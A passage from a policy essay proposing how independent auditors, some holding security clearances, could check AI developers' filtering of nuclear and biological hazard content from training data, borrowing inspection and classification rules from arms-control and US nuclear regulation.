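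A search restricted to a list can miss hazards that aren't on it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added the Novichok family of nerve agents to its lists only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury. The convention already banned using such chemicals as weapons, but a test limited to listed substances could have missed them. An auditor restricted to known hazards would have the same weakness.

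The rules about inspectors are worth copying too. A country can reject an individual inspector in advance, but not once it has been notified of an inspection. Under the same rule, a developer could keep out someone who had recently worked for a rival, but could not delay an audit by objecting to the whole team.

### Smaller teams and two reports

The usual objection to requiring clearance is that too few auditors would have it and nobody else could check their work. METR, Apollo and university groups employ people who don't hold a Q clearance, including some who couldn't get one because they aren't American. People who already have one are more likely to understand warheads than filtering pipelines. Clearance holders also give up some of their freedom to comment, so the requirement could prevent the experts best able to criticise a weak audit from doing so.

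Splitting the audit team would address much of the concern about how many people need access, because only a few readers would have to open the flagged documents. Engineers without clearance could check the filter's logs, thresholds and coverage, and statisticians could choose the sample by document number. Nuclear documents should go to readers with a Q clearance. For biology documents, background checks and a criminal penalty for leaks would probably be enough, and would allow foreign experts to take part.

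The developer could go further and give each reader only one topic, so that nobody sees the whole collection. But readers might then miss that two documents on different topics, each apparently harmless, are dangerous together. At least one trusted person should see the worst cases from every topic.

Someone who is allowed to read the data might not be allowed to decide how it is classified. According to eCFR's *Classifying and Declassifying Matter Containing RD, FRD, or TFNI*, only specially trained or authorised people may decide that a document contains Restricted Data, and only within their own field. An audit should have such a person available from the start, because waiting for a ruling could delay a release.

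Writing the report in two versions would let the public see more of it. American officials have long had a model for this in the Code of Federal Regulations. An older version of its section *Use of classified addendums* directed authors to put Restricted Data in a separate addendum where practical, and to acknowledge the addendum's existence unless doing so would itself reveal a secret. Where separation wasn't practical, it encouraged them to write an unclassified version of documents that interested the public.

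The public version of a filter audit could give the verdict, the overall counts and a list of any access the developer refused. The full version would identify the documents and explain what the filter missed. Some statistics belong only in the full version. For example, if the public version reported that the filter caught 95% of web pages but only 40% of scanned documents, an attacker could learn that scanning a page makes it more likely to get into the next corpus.

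The auditor should destroy its copies and reading notes once the developer can no longer dispute the result. Destroying them sooner would reduce the risk of a leak but make an honest mistake impossible to correct. The developer's archive would still hold the originals, and an independent operator could keep a sealed list of document numbers, which would be useless without the archive.

None of this lets the public judge whether the readers drew the line in the right place. A second cleared team, chosen by a different body, could reread part of the sample, and the public report could include both teams' counts. A cleared committee of legislators could compare the public and confidential versions of the report. American rules already forbid officials from classifying nuclear information to hide mistakes, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition. An audit law should apply the same ban to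 the confidential version and let the auditor appeal secrecy decisions to someone outside the agency that made them.
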